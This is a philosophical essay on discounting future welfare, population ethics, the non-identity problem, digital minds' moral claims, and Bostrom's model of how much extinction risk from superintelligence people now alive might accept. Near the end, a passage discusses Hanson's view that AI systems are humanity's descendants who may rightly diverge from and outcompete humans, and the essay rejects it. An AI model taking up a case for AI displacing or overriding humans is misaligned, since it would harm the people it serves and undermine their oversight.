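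Ignoring tiny chances also creates problems, which the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have explored. Suppose you can save 1,000 people for certain. You would surely accept a 99% chance of saving a million instead, and then a 98.01% chance of saving a billion. If you keep cutting the probability by 1% in return for a thousand times as many lives, after about 2,060 steps you have less than one chance in a billion of saving anyone. If you would rather save the 1,000 for certain than take that last gamble, you must either refuse one of the trades along the way, however many more lives it could save, or accept that each option can be better than the one before it even though the last is worse than the first.

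A fixed cut-off can also allow a large combined risk when many people use it. Suppose 10,000 laboratories all ignore risks of up to one in a million, and each runs one experiment a year with that chance of starting a deadly pandemic. Each experiment would be acceptable under the cut-off, but the chance of at least one pandemic over a century would be about 63%.

The obvious remedy is to judge the experiments together, but then we should judge donations together too. In the earlier example, £1 billion in grants lowers the chance of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence by one in 100,000, and one £10,000 donation lowers it by only one in ten billion. Greaves and MacAskill point out that nobody calls it fanatical to wear a seat belt against a one in a million risk of death, and the chance that the whole £1 billion averts the catastrophe is ten times larger. A government deciding whether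 to spend £1 billion can't easily dismiss that chance as too small to matter, although an individual donor perhaps can dismiss theirs.

Tarsney has argued that we may ignore some tiny chances, but fewer of them the more uncertain we are about how much good and bad the world contains apart from our choice. He thinks we are probably uncertain enough that the foundation must still fund the research if doing so has the higher expected value, but he considers the case borderline. Any such permission also applies to gambles with near-term effects. If the foundation may turn down a one in 50 trillion chance of saving humanity a thousand years from now, it may also turn down the same chance of saving as many people tomorrow.

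## Do people who may never exist have a claim on us now?

Sealing a nuclear waste store protects people in the far future who, on the obvious description of the case, will be born whatever the government does. Preventing human extinction allows people to be born who would otherwise never exist. Someone who gives less weight to later people may still think it is worth a great deal to allow those births, if there would be enough of them. But the number would make no difference to someone who gives no weight to people whose existence depends on our choice.

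Giving possible people no weight isn't a form of discounting, because it doesn't depend on when they would live. A couple deciding this evening whether to have a child face the same question as a planner thinking about the year 3000. Someone who holds this view can also set δ to zero and care as much about a child who is certain to be born in 2326 as about a child alive today.

### Three futures and four ways to rank them

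Suppose a virus has made all ten billion people now alive infertile but does them no other harm. A cure would lower each person's lifetime welfare from 60 to 58, where zero is a life neither worth living nor worse than nothing. After the cure, humanity could have either a comfortable future, in which another 100 billion people live at 50 each, or a crowded one, in which ten trillion people live at 1 each, with lives barely worth living. The table gives populations and totals in billions.

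| Future | People now | Later people | Total view | Average view | Critical-level view (level of 20) | Narrow person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 10 at 60 | none | 600 | 60 | 400 | 600 |
| Comfortable survival | 10 at 58 | 100 at 50 | 5,580 | 50.7 | 3,380 | 580 |
| Crowded survival | 10 at 58 | 10,000 at 1 | 10,580 | 1.06 | −189,620 | 580 |

The total view adds up everyone's welfare, so it ranks crowded survival first and extinction last. The average view divides that sum by the number of people. It ranks extinction first, but only because later people would be worse off than people now. If later people in the comfortable future had a welfare level of 70, the average in that future would be 68.9, and that future would rank first.

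A critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount, here 20, from the welfare of each life before adding them up, so a new life makes the world better only if its welfare is above 20. On this view, the comfortable future is best, and extinction is better than the crowded future. A narrow person-affecting view counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. Here, those are the ten billion people alive now, who are better off without the cure, so extinction ranks first. A real catastrophe would probably kill people alive now too, so even on this view we have a reason to prevent one. Some models of the risk from advanced AI count only people now alive.

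Schmidt and Barrett point out that the argument for the long-term value of preventing extinction is easiest to make if adding happy lives makes the future better. Some theories deny this and treat extinction as neutral, or even good, apart from its effects on people living today.

In *The Wellbeing of Future Generations*, Broome argues that governments should not ignore how their policies affect the number of people. A simple example supports him against the view that the size of the future population is neutral, neither good nor bad in itself. If having no child is exactly as good as having a child with a wellbeing level of 50, and exactly as good as having the same child with a level of 80, then having the child at 50 must be as good as having the child at 80, which is plainly false. A defender of neutrality can reply that the options with and without the child are incomparable rather than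 equally good, but this reply gives a government less guidance about which to choose.

### The repugnant conclusion

On the total view, ten trillion lives that are barely worth living are better than 100 billion good ones. The view implies that for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and it is the main reason people reject the total view.

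The alternatives have problems too. If everyone alive had a welfare of −50, creating more people at −40 would be an improvement on the average view, although their lives would be worse than nothing. On the critical-level view, with the level set at 20, adding a life worth living at 10 makes things worse. Adding 100 people at 10 lowers the total by 1,000, while adding ten people at −50 lowers it by only 700. On this view, it is therefore better to create ten people in misery than 100 people who are glad to be alive.

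Parfit also showed how a series of apparently harmless steps leads to the repugnant conclusion. Ten people start with a welfare level of 60 each, and ten more are added at 20. It is hard to see how this makes things worse, since the new people have lives worth living and the first ten lose nothing. Welfare is then shared equally and the total rises slightly, so that all twenty people live at 41. That looks like an improvement, because total welfare, average welfare and equality have all increased. But there are now twice as many people as at the start, and the original ten are worse off. Repeating the two steps often enough produces a huge population with lives barely worth living.

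Avoiding the conclusion requires rejecting one of the steps or denying that "better than" carries over from each step to the next. Some philosophers instead accept the conclusion, arguing that our intuitions about such cases are unreliable because we can't imagine the difference between a billion and a trillion people.

### How discounting changes the totals

A positive δ reduces the total view's large sums and can appear to solve the problem. Suppose 100 million people are born each year after the cure. Comfortable survival then lasts 1,000 years and crowded survival lasts 100,000. If we discount each life from its year of birth at a δ of 1%, later people add only 500 to the comfortable future and 10 to the crowded one. The totals become 1,080 for comfortable survival, 600 for extinction and 590 for crowded survival.

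But this result depends on the larger population being spread over a longer time. If the ten trillion people were instead born during the same thousand years as the 100 billion, at ten billion a year, a δ of 1% would reduce the weight of both groups in the same proportion. The crowded future would then come out ahead again, by 1,580 to 1,080. The repugnant conclusion concerns trading quality of life for a larger population, and discounting doesn't affect that trade among people who live at the same time.

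Discounting also can't make possible people count in a theory that excludes them. On the narrow person-affecting view, the cure takes 20 billion units of welfare from people alive now and gives nothing to anyone who counts, even if δ is zero. By contrast, a planner who gives all later people a weight of 1/500 will choose the cure if it leads to more than 200 billion lives at a welfare level of 50. If she expects 10^14 such lives, she will judge the benefit to be 500 times as large as the loss.

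Two people who refuse to pay for the cure may have very different reasons. One may think that later people matter, but that too few of them will live to make up for the low weight they have. She would change her mind if she learned that humanity was likely to last a million years. The other thinks that failing to create people wrongs nobody and makes nothing worse, so the length of the future is irrelevant to her.

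### A policy that changes who is born

A narrow person-affecting view is much less plausible about nuclear waste than about the cure, where it may seem reasonable because nobody who never exists can complain. Suppose a government must choose between a cheap waste store that will leak in 2326 and an expensive one that won't. The cheap store keeps electricity prices low, which affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. As a result, different children are born, as in Greaves's example of helping an old woman across the road.

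McMahan (2021) thinks that within about 100 years of large shifts in energy and social policy, the vast majority of people alive would be people who would not have existed without those shifts. By 2326, perhaps nobody living near the store would have existed under the other policy.

Imagine that the leak gives 10,000 people a disease that kills them at fifty, after lives well worth living. If the government had built the expensive store, a different 10,000 people would have lived there to eighty. The government's choice did not make the people with the disease worse off, because they would not have existed if it had chosen differently. If an act can be bad only by being worse for somebody, the leak is no objection to the cheap store. This is the non-identity problem, which Mogensen raised in defending a discount for kinship.

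This case is a problem for narrow person-affecting views because most people think it is wrong to build the cheap store, and that what happens in 2326 is what makes it wrong. The narrow view gives no weight to either group of 10,000, since whether each group ever exists depends on what the government chooses. That leaves only the people alive now or soon, who gain from cheap electricity.

One of Parfit's own examples is a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a child. If she waited several years, she would have a different child and could give it a better start in life. Her friends want to tell her that having a baby now will be worse for her child, but it won't be worse for the child she would have now, who would otherwise never exist. Parfit held that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. This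 explains what is wrong with the leak, but it doesn't cover choices that also affect how many people will live, such as whether to pay for the cure.

He also worried about how his argument would affect public policy. *Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology* (2020) quotes a passage in which he asks whether we should go on pretending that such policies are against the interests of people in the further future. He knew this wasn't true, but he didn't want anyone to conclude that it was acceptable to care less about those people.

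A different solution is to change what counts as a benefit. In *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, Parfit (2017) defends wide person-affecting principles, under which causing someone to exist with a good life benefits that person, even though not existing would not have been worse for them. The expensive store then gives 10,000 people a greater benefit than the cheap one gives a different 10,000. But if existence is a benefit, creating ten trillion people benefits all of them, and the crowded future becomes attractive again unless another principle limits how such small benefits add up.

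### Miserable lives and happy ones

Most people treat creating happiness and creating misery differently. If a couple know that any child they conceive this year will live for a few years in constant pain, they have a strong reason to wait. If they know the child would be happy, few people think the couple must have it, or that they wrong anybody by staying childless. Philosophers call this difference the asymmetry.

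It is difficult to defend the view that we have a duty not to create a miserable child but no duty to create a happy one. A narrow person-affecting view can explain why there is no duty to create the happy child, but it can't explain the duty not to create the miserable one, since neither child exists yet. The total view explains why creating the miserable child is bad, but it also treats the happy child's happiness as an equally strong reason to conceive. Changing δ doesn't solve either problem, because discounting reduces the weight of later happiness and later misery at the same rate.

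Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, tries to keep the asymmetry by distinguishing between reasons that can require us to do something and reasons that can only permit it. On his view, the suffering in a possible life gives us a requiring reason not to create that life, while the happiness in it gives us only a permitting reason to create it. Parents may therefore have a child whose life will be mostly happy, but they don't have to. Without the permitting reason, it would be wrong to have almost any child, since nearly every life contains some suffering.

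Pummer argues that his view also solves the non-identity problem. If the people near the leaking store would spend years in pain and the people near the safe store would not, there is a requiring reason against the leak, even though the two groups are different people. The view's implications are less clear if the disease killed its victims painlessly in their sleep at fifty. They would have thirty fewer years of happiness than the people near the safe store but no more suffering, and on this view happiness in possible lives doesn't create requiring reasons.

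The asymmetry also matters for extinction. A strict version counts the misery of possible people in full but ignores their happiness. Suppose 1% of the 100 billion people in the comfortable future have lives at −50, and everyone else is happy. Only the misery counts, so there are 50 billion units against survival, on top of the 20 billion that people now lose because of the cure. On this version, extinction would be better even if the cure took nothing from people now. Pummer allows happiness to justify creating lives, so he can say that a generation may keep humanity going despite the suffering this will involve, but he can't say on the same grounds that it must.

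### Being glad that the policy was chosen

The philosopher Duncan Purves uses the non-identity problem to defend a kind of discounting. As Lloyd explains his argument, the further in the future somebody lives, the more likely she is to owe her existence to a policy adopted today. If her life is worth living, she has some reason to be glad of that policy, even if it also harms her. So policymakers may give less weight to the harms a policy causes further in the future.

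One way to make this precise is to let q be the probability that a victim would have existed anyway, and k the weight on harm to somebody who owes her existence to the policy. The overall weight on a harm is then

W = q + (1 − q) · k

Suppose k is 0.4 and a leak harms 1,000 people. If it happens in five years, almost all the victims would have existed anyway, so q is 0.99 and they count as 994 people. If q has fallen to 0.5 after fifty years, the victims of a leak then count as 700. After 300 years, when q is practically zero, they count as 400.

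This weight falls quickly over the first few generations and then stays at k forever, so a constant δ would approximate it poorly. The weight may not change many decisions. If leaving the old store unsealed will kill 10,000 people in 2326, those deaths count as 4,000 present ones when k is 0.4, and the government should still fund the seal instead of saving 1,000 people now. It should save the 1,000 only if k is below a tenth.

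Purves restricts the argument to policies that will not give anyone a life that isn't worth living. If the leak caused children to be born so ill that their lives were worse than nothing, they would have no reason to be glad of the policy. The discount also applies only to harms from policies that affect who is born. Lloyd notes that distance in time is just a proxy for this effect. If we knew that a woman living in 2326 would have existed under either policy, Purves's argument would give us no reason to discount harm to her.

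Being glad to exist probably does not weaken a complaint at all. Many people have grandparents who met because a war drove them from their homes. These grandchildren can be glad to be alive without thinking that the war was any less wrong, or that an invader planning it should have counted their births as offsetting some of the harm. The same is true when the war harms people who exist because of it. If an army left landmines behind, a woman who lost her leg to one in 1990 would hardly have a weaker complaint than a neighbour with the same injury because her parents had met in a refugee camp.

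Purves could answer that the war was wrong because it harmed people who already existed, and that a policy is different if it harms only people who owe their existence to it. The cheap waste store might be such a policy. But this answer works only if the non-identity problem is a reason to care less about these victims. Parfit thought it made no moral difference. The people near the store are glad to be alive, but that doesn't give the government much reason to choose their early deaths over the longer lives of the people who could have lived there instead.

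### Rights that come before birth

So far the question has been how much good a possible life does, but people also have rights. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that distant future people have rights against us now. He thinks that these rights are weaker than those of living people, but that protecting them should still be a key moral priority.

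Floris asks us to imagine a society that can spend money either on preventing the worst effects of climate change on people two thousand years from now or on trivial benefits for itself. It chooses the trivial benefits. A century later, another generation solves the problem, and nobody in the distant future suffers. Floris thinks the first generation still wronged the distant people at the moment it made its decision, because it ignored their claims.

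This means that distant people must have rights today, although they don't exist yet. Floris calls them expected persons, meaning people who are likely enough to exist. He compares them to the dead, whose wishes we can respect although they no longer exist. He excludes merely possible persons, who might exist but won't. He answers the non-identity problem with the philosopher Rahul Kumar's argument that we can owe something to whoever will live at a certain time without knowing or settling who that will be. For example, a school that fails to repair its roof wrongs next year's pupils, whichever children enrol.

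Floris then argues that expected persons have a lower status than living ones:

1. Living people have rights because they are persons, while distant future people now have rights because they are expected persons.
2. Being an expected person matters only because being a person matters.
3. If one thing is valuable only for the sake of another, the other is more valuable.
4. So living people now have a higher moral status, and their rights are more stringent when other things are equal.

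He illustrates the third step with education. The opportunity to teach children in a deprived area is valuable only because teaching them is valuable, so the teaching is worth more than the opportunity.

Floris doesn't say that people matter less because they live later. When the people of 4026 are alive, they will have the same status we have now, and a higher status than people still to come. He leaves open whether status rises with the probability of existing or is the same for everyone above some threshold. If there is a threshold, a child who will be conceived next year has the same status today as someone born two thousand years from now. Either way, his argument doesn't produce a yearly rate like δ.

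How much protection this gives distant people depends on what is at stake for each side. In the climate case, severe harm to them outweighs trivial benefits to us, just as most people who rank humans above animals would still accept slight pain to spare an animal agony. But Floris changes the case so that the money would relieve severe, lasting hunger among people alive now. If both sides' interests are equally weighty, he thinks the hungry should come first. He concludes that improving the far future can be a key moral priority, as weak longtermism claims, but not the most important one.

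The step from derived value to lower value is the weakest part of the argument. A concert ticket is valuable only because it gets you into the concert. It is worth less to you than the concert if the concert might be cancelled, but just as much if it is certain to get you in. Likewise, the opportunity to teach is worth less than teaching because it may not lead to any teaching. If we give less weight to people who may never exist for the same reason, we are discounting for the risk of extinction, which people who count everyone equally already accept.

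The inequality also depends on judging people's status at the moment we act. Suppose someone hides a bomb under a nursery school with a timer set for ten years, and nobody will find it. None of the children it will kill have been conceived. Planting it seems no less wrong than planting one set to kill the same number of children this afternoon. By the time the bomb kills them, its victims will be persons in the full sense. Floris rejects the view that rights are violated only when the victims exist, because it can't explain how the first generation in his climate story wronged anybody. But we could say that this generation acted wrongly by taking a reckless risk, like a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone.

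If every generation gives itself priority, the losses can add up. *Chasing Infinities* quotes Parfit's warning that if each generation protects its own members by imposing greater losses on later ones, "we and our successors might together wreck the Earth." Suppose each generation can gain 10 units of welfare by imposing a loss of 12 on the next, and thinks its higher status justifies this. Every generation after the first then gains 10 and loses 12, so they would all have been better off if none had claimed priority. Floris requires priority only when interests are equally weighty, so he could condemn these choices, but only if the difference in status is too small to outweigh the extra 2 units.

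He doesn't quantify that difference, but his case against strong longtermism requires him to. If saving more people can make up for weaker rights, 10^14 people with slightly weaker rights will still outweigh the living. If the number of people saved doesn't matter at all, a government may have to save one person today rather than the 10,000 in 2326, which few people would accept.

Floris's account also works better for protecting later generations than for ensuring that they exist. Suppose everyone alive decides to refuse the cure for infertility, and nothing will change their minds. The people who would have been born are then merely possible persons, so they have no rights that the decision could violate. Anyone who thinks the decision is wrong has to explain why in another way, perhaps by what it takes from people alive now, or by the value of the lives that the unborn people would have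 had.

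## Do richer or more capable future lives count for less, or for more?

Suppose people will certainly live near the waste store in 2326 and will be ten times as rich as people are now. An official who counts their welfare in full still has a good reason not to spend much on making them richer, because an extra pound adds less to a rich person's welfare than to a poorer person's.

If η in the Ramsey formula is constant, the weight on an extra pound for someone x times as rich as people today is

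x^(−η)

An extra pound for people ten times as rich as people today counts for 0.1 as much as a pound now when η is 1, and 0.01 as much when η is 2. A project that costs people today £100 must therefore bring those later people at least £1,000 if η is 1, or £10,000 if η is 2, to be worth it. People will be ten times as rich in about 180 years at the 1.3% annual growth that Stern assumed, or in about 115 years at the 2% that Nordhaus assumed.

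These weights apply only to small gains and losses. If a disaster halves everyone's income, someone ten times as rich loses as much welfare as a person today when η is 1, and a tenth as much when η is 2.

### How much people have and how well they live

Future people may also be better off in ways other than wealth. Lloyd mentions the argument that if they will live longer or happier lives than we do, fairness gives us a reason to help people now first. Prioritarians think a unit of welfare matters more when it goes to someone badly off. As Greaves explains, they add up a function of welfare, rather than welfare itself, and this function rises more and more slowly as welfare increases. If the function is the square root, raising someone's welfare from 25 to 26 adds about 0.10 to the total, while raising it from 100 to 101 adds about 0.05, or about half as much.

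Richer people do not always have lower priority. Imagine a rich woman in 2326 who is in constant pain. Her wealth is a reason not to send her money, but not a reason to count her pain for less. Because her life is going badly, a prioritarian will care more about relieving her pain than about giving the same relief to a poorer but happier person today.

When a later person is both richer and happier, the two reductions multiply. If a pound brings her a tenth as much welfare as it would bring someone today, and her welfare counts for half as much, the pound counts for a twentieth as much. But an analyst who has already raised η from 1 to 2 out of concern for the worse off shouldn't also give her welfare less weight, because that would count the same concern twice.

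### Does a rich person's death matter less?

Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, mentions lower living standards separately from grave harms such as deaths from escaped radiation. The argument for giving less weight to richer people's losses applies only to living standards. If a radiation leak kills a woman in 2326, she loses her whole life rather than a small part of her income, and if her wealth makes her life better, she loses more than a poorer victim would.

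Giving priority to the worse off doesn't generally reduce the weight on saving a better-off future person's life. A child who dies in infancy has had hardly any life, whichever century she is born in, so saving a child who will reach a lifetime welfare of 100 must count for at least as much as saving one who will reach 25, however strongly we favour the worse off. For adults, the result depends on how strong that priority is. If we value each life at the square root of its lifetime welfare, a death halfway through life reduces the total by 2.9 for the person who would have reached 100 and by 1.5 for the one who would have reached 25. A function that favours the worse off much more strongly could reverse that order, because the better-off adult has already had twice as much welfare as the other would get from a full life.

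An analyst who expresses deaths in money can still discount them for wealth by accident. Suppose she values preventing a death today at £2 million, and η is 1, so a pound matters a tenth as much to someone ten times as rich. Future people who are that rich would therefore pay ten times as much to avoid the same risk. She should value preventing one of their deaths at £20 million, then count each of those pounds for a tenth, which gives £2 million again. If she forgets to raise the value first, she counts the later death for a tenth of a present one. The economists Summers and Zeckhauser note in *Policymaking for Posterity* that the value of goods other than money tends to rise disproportionately with income, and they treat this as a reason to do more about problems such as global warming.

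### When the beneficiaries are poorer

If later people are poorer than we are, both arguments reverse. An extra pound for someone with a tenth of our income counts as much as £10 for us when η is 1, and as much as £100 when η is 2. If consumption shrinks by 1% a year, η is 2 and δ is 0.1%, the social discount rate is −1.9%, so a pound next year is worth more than a pound now. Giving priority to the worse off would also increase the weight on later people's welfare.

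The people who benefit from a policy later can be poorer than those who pay for it now, even while the world gets richer. Schelling (2000), in *Intergenerational and International Discounting*, points out that for at least the first fifty years, rich countries will bear the costs of cutting emissions, and the benefits will go to countries that are now poor. Suppose a Danish taxpayer on £40,000 a year pays to protect a Bangladeshi farmer's granddaughter, who will earn £4,000. If η is 1, a pound does her ten times as much good as it does the taxpayer, even though she may be three times as rich as her grandfather. An economist who compares only the average incomes of the two generations would give her gains less weight than the taxpayer's costs, when they should get more.

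### Minds that gain more from less

Suppose medicine lets people in 2326 live to 160. If a leak kills one of them at 40, she loses 120 years of life, while someone who would have died at 80 loses 40. Temporal impartiality (a δ of zero) doesn't imply that every life contains the same amount of welfare, so someone who accepts it could count her death as equal to three deaths at 40 today.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that the differences could become far greater if some computers have experiences and desires. They call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The philosopher Robert Nozick had imagined such a being, the "utility monster", as an objection to utilitarianism, which seems to require everyone else to sacrifice themselves for the monster.

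Their simplest argument is that digital minds could need less energy than humans. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. These figures are only illustrative, but a δ of 1% would take about 480 years to cancel an advantage that large, and a δ of 0.1% would take about 4,800.

Digital minds might also feel more intensely than we do. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having more offspring, while no single meal or mating affects its reproduction nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, and engineers designing digital minds wouldn't have to copy that imbalance.

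A digital mind could also run thousands of times faster than a brain and experience thousands of years of life in one calendar year. Up to a point, running a mind twice as fast takes about twice as much hardware, which could run two slower minds instead, so the gain is smaller than it sounds. But all the extra life goes to one individual who already exists, so even someone who gives no weight to possible people has to count it.

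### Does welfare really grow like this?

Much depends on what welfare is. If it consists of satisfied preferences, an engineer could build a mind whose only wish is that there be at least fourteen stars, and that wish would stay satisfied for billions of years using almost no resources. Few people would conclude that the mind's life was going very well, so some philosophers exclude unreasonable preferences. Shulman and Bostrom reply that digital minds could have ordinary desires, such as for company or knowledge, and satisfy them in virtual reality with few resources.

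An engineer can't give a machine stronger preferences just by multiplying every number in its utility function by a thousand. The usual mathematics of preference describes only how one agent ranks its own options, so the machine would make exactly the same choices as before. The larger numbers therefore can't by themselves give it a stronger claim than a human has.

We also don't know how welfare changes with the size of a mind. If doubling the hardware less than doubles the welfare, resources produce the most welfare when spread across vast numbers of tiny minds, and insects may already have a greater total capacity for welfare than humanity. If it more than doubles the welfare, concentrating resources in a few giant minds is best. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient. That seems right, but it gives us no estimate of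 how much better another size would be.

A digital mind might also have no welfare at all, no matter how fast it is or how little it costs to run. Ali Ladak, of the Sentience Institute, thinks AI systems capable of good or bad experiences should have moral standing, but points out that a system could be highly sophisticated without having any.

### What equal status can limit

Someone could accept that digital minds would gain more from resources but deny that this strengthens their claims. A hospital with one free bed, for example, doesn't give it to the more cheerful patient. Some philosophers go further and hold that nothing can have a higher moral status than human beings. Others, including Shelly Kagan, think that status depends on psychological capacities and could rise above the human level. But even if everyone has the same status, equal concern for everyone's interests could still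 favour whoever has more to gain. Equal status limits the claims of digital minds only if it also means something like an equal share for each person.

Giving priority to the worse off also favors humans, but perhaps not enough to outweigh a digital mind's larger gains. Suppose a human has a welfare of 25 and a digital mind has 2,500, and the same resources would add 1 unit for the human or 120 for the digital mind. If we value each life by the square root of its welfare, each unit the digital mind gains counts for about a tenth as much as the human's, so its total gain still counts for about twelve times as much.

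Equal shares don't protect humans from large numbers of digital minds either. In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, Mathers objects that Shulman and Bostrom fail to distinguish one mind outweighing a human from many minds together doing so. None of a million digital minds with ordinary human welfare is a utility monster, but an egalitarian has to count each of them. If ten billion humans share a basic income equally and 990 billion digital minds then join the scheme, every payment falls by 99%, possibly to a sum that digital minds can live on comfortably but humans can't survive on.

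Shulman and Bostrom suggest that we could limit how fast digital minds reproduce, just as we would probably limit human reproduction if people could have a baby every few minutes. Even counting digital minds may be difficult. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a being that can split into a hundred copies and later merge again. He thinks there may be no definite answer to whether it deserves as much consideration as one person or as a hundred.

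A compromise could avoid most of the conflict. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 99.99% of all resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. Someone who wants the greatest total welfare would get almost everything they want. If the economy grows to a million times its present size, humans would be a hundred times as rich as they are now. Extra wealth benefits them less the more they have, so they would lose little by giving up the rest. It would be difficult to make the agreement last once digital minds vastly outnumber the humans it protects.

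### Does it matter whether they are like us?

Some people might care less about digital minds, or about humans in the far future, just because they will be so different from us. In *Intergenerational discounting*, Schelling (1995) suggests that time may work as a kind of distance, and that we prefer beneficiaries who are closer to us in time, place, culture and kinship. Lloyd reports that Schelling and fellow economist Jerome Rothenberg explain discounting by reduced empathy for people whose culture, values and way of life we expect to differ from our own.

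In *Social bias, not time bias*, Greene (2024) thinks the way people actually weigh later generations' welfare against their own is best interpreted as discounting for social distance, and that social distance is a better reason for discounting than time itself. Researchers can also measure how concern falls with social distance, so he proposes that economists use a social discount rate based on it instead of a pure time preference.

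Weaker empathy may partly come from failing to imagine future suffering vividly, though. In the experiments in *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, participants felt less empathy for future suffering than for present suffering, even though they expected both to be equally painful. They also gave less to a charity that helps future people than to a similar one that helps people now. The difference in empathy shrank when the researchers prompted them to imagine the future suffering more vividly.

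Similarity, like shared values, doesn't fade at a fixed yearly rate, and a city lawyer may have little in common with some people alive today. If difference weakens her reasons to protect strangers in 2326, it also weakens her reasons to protect people unlike her now. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing human groups and abusing animals. Differences do affect what helps someone. A digital mind doesn't need clean water, but if it can suffer, that difference is no reason to care less about its suffering.

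### Are AI systems our descendants?

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), the economist and former AI researcher Robin Hanson argues that people who fear AI because it is strange fail to see that future human-level AIs are "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" for whatever parts of us shape our own and our descendants' behaviour, and says most of these have been in culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. He argues that we are now giving AI systems our tendencies to value things like friendship, law and art, and that they will pass these on to the systems they build. Natural selection generally favours creatures that help their descendants, even very different ones, so he thinks an instinct to fight our AI descendants is an evolutionary mistake.

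Hanson compares AI with space travel. Someone might argue that nobody should leave Earth, because space is so large that its inhabitants would eventually dominate and might kill everyone at home. He thinks this argument is plainly wrong when made before any space people exist, since they too would be our descendants. But we know that settlers in space would be people with lives of their own, and it is disputed whether that is true of AI.

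His argument from evolution has a wider gap. We don't have a reason to follow a tendency just because natural selection favours it. If we did, men would have a reason to father as many children as they could by deception. The argument also relies heavily on the word "descendant". A teacher may pass on more of her values to her pupils than to her own son, but she needn't regard them as her children or accept them as replacements for him. Kinship might support concern for AI systems if our relationship with them resembled a family one, but shared culture alone doesn't make it one.

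In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson answers the worry about consciousness by saying that we know very little about which physical systems have experiences, so people who alter their own brains and bodies also risk losing consciousness. That is a good reason to be careful with brain implants, but someone who gets an implant starts with a brain we are confident is conscious. We don't have that starting point with AI. If AI systems turned out to have no experiences, a world that contained only them would have nobody whose life could go well.

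He also argues that descendants have always changed their values, often against their ancestors' wishes, and eventually won most conflicts with them. Ancestors still made great sacrifices for their descendants. Preventing AI from doing what descendants have always done would require unprecedented power over the future. Our great-grandparents would probably dislike much about how we live, but they would still recognise our love for our children. An AI system might learn to talk about love without caring about anyone. If its values could drift that far, we have a reason to be more careful about what we build. If human values could drift as far without AI, we should worry about that too.

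Human ties give a more direct reason to favour humans. Shulman and Bostrom consider the view that a species or community may put its own members first, as states do with their citizens. If this preference depends on species, it excludes every digital mind, however much it resembles us. But if it depends on taking part in each other's lives, an AI assistant that has worked with a family for thirty years may have a stronger claim on them than a stranger abroad.

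Even if AI systems are our descendants, they wouldn't be entitled to displace us. Parents can leave everything to their children and hope they live very differently, but a son who kills his parents to inherit their house sooner wrongs them, however well he will use it.

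## How much risk from advanced AI does a low weight on the future permit?

Advanced AI might kill everyone, or it might cure the diseases that will otherwise kill the people alive today. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how much of that risk is worth accepting if only people now alive count. He defines superintelligence loosely, as AI that far surpasses human abilities. He thinks building it is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette, because the patient may die during the operation but will soon die without it.

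This is a narrow person-affecting view, like the one on which nobody should pay for the infertility cure. Bostrom doesn't claim that it is right, and he leaves it to later work to count future generations as well.

### Forty years against 1,400

Worldwide, life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom assumes the average person has 40 years left. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If a superintelligence developed medicine that kept everybody's risk at that level, people would live about another 1,400 years on average.

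Suppose the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never, and a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once. Launching increases the average person's life expectancy if

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

This holds as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The threshold is so high because the average remaining life with superintelligence, 1,400 years, is 35 times the 40 years people stand to lose. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life to only 60 years, the threshold would be 33%. Bostrom considers 1,400 years a cautious figure because it assumes that accidents and infections would stay as common as they are among young people today. But a longer life would hardly raise the threshold, which is already close to 100%.

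The calculation treats each extra year of life as equally valuable, no matter how many years a person already has. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or end it immediately, and his more elaborate models account for this.

### Discounting a living person's own later years

A planner with a positive δ has to apply it to the later years of people now alive as well. If a woman alive today has a constant yearly chance m of dying, and each year of her life has quality q, the discounted value of her remaining life is

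q / (m + δ)

If δ is zero and q is 1, this is her life expectancy. If δ is 3%, a life with 40 years left is worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or 18.2 years, and a life with 1,400 years left is worth 32.6. The longer life is worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, so the highest acceptable risk falls to 44%. If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises to 72%.

| δ | Highest acceptable risk if later life is equally good | If later life is twice as good |
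|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 99% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 80% |
| 3% | 44% | 72% |
| 5% | 32% | 66% |

The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* agree with these limits. If safety never improves, δ is 3% and life after launch is no better, people should launch at once when the risk is 20% and never launch when it is 50%. If life after launch is twice as good, they should launch when the risk is 50% but not when it is 80%.

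So among people who count only the living, those who care less about the future should accept less risk from AI, because they could lose their lives now and most of what they could gain lies centuries away.

### Launch now or wait?

Developers could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom assumes that this work cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year. During the wait, about 170,000 people die every day and miss any benefits a successful launch would have brought them.

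Let m₀ and q₀ be the yearly chance of death and the quality of life before a launch, and m₁ and q₁ the same quantities after a successful one. If the risk falls continuously at a rate r, the best time to launch is when it reaches

p* = [m₀ + δ − (q₀/q₁)(m₁ + δ)] / (m₀ + δ + r)

If the risk is already below p*, waiting loses more than it gains. When the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105. For a risk of 50% today, the best waiting times are as follows.

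| δ | Wait if later life is equally good | Wait if later life is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

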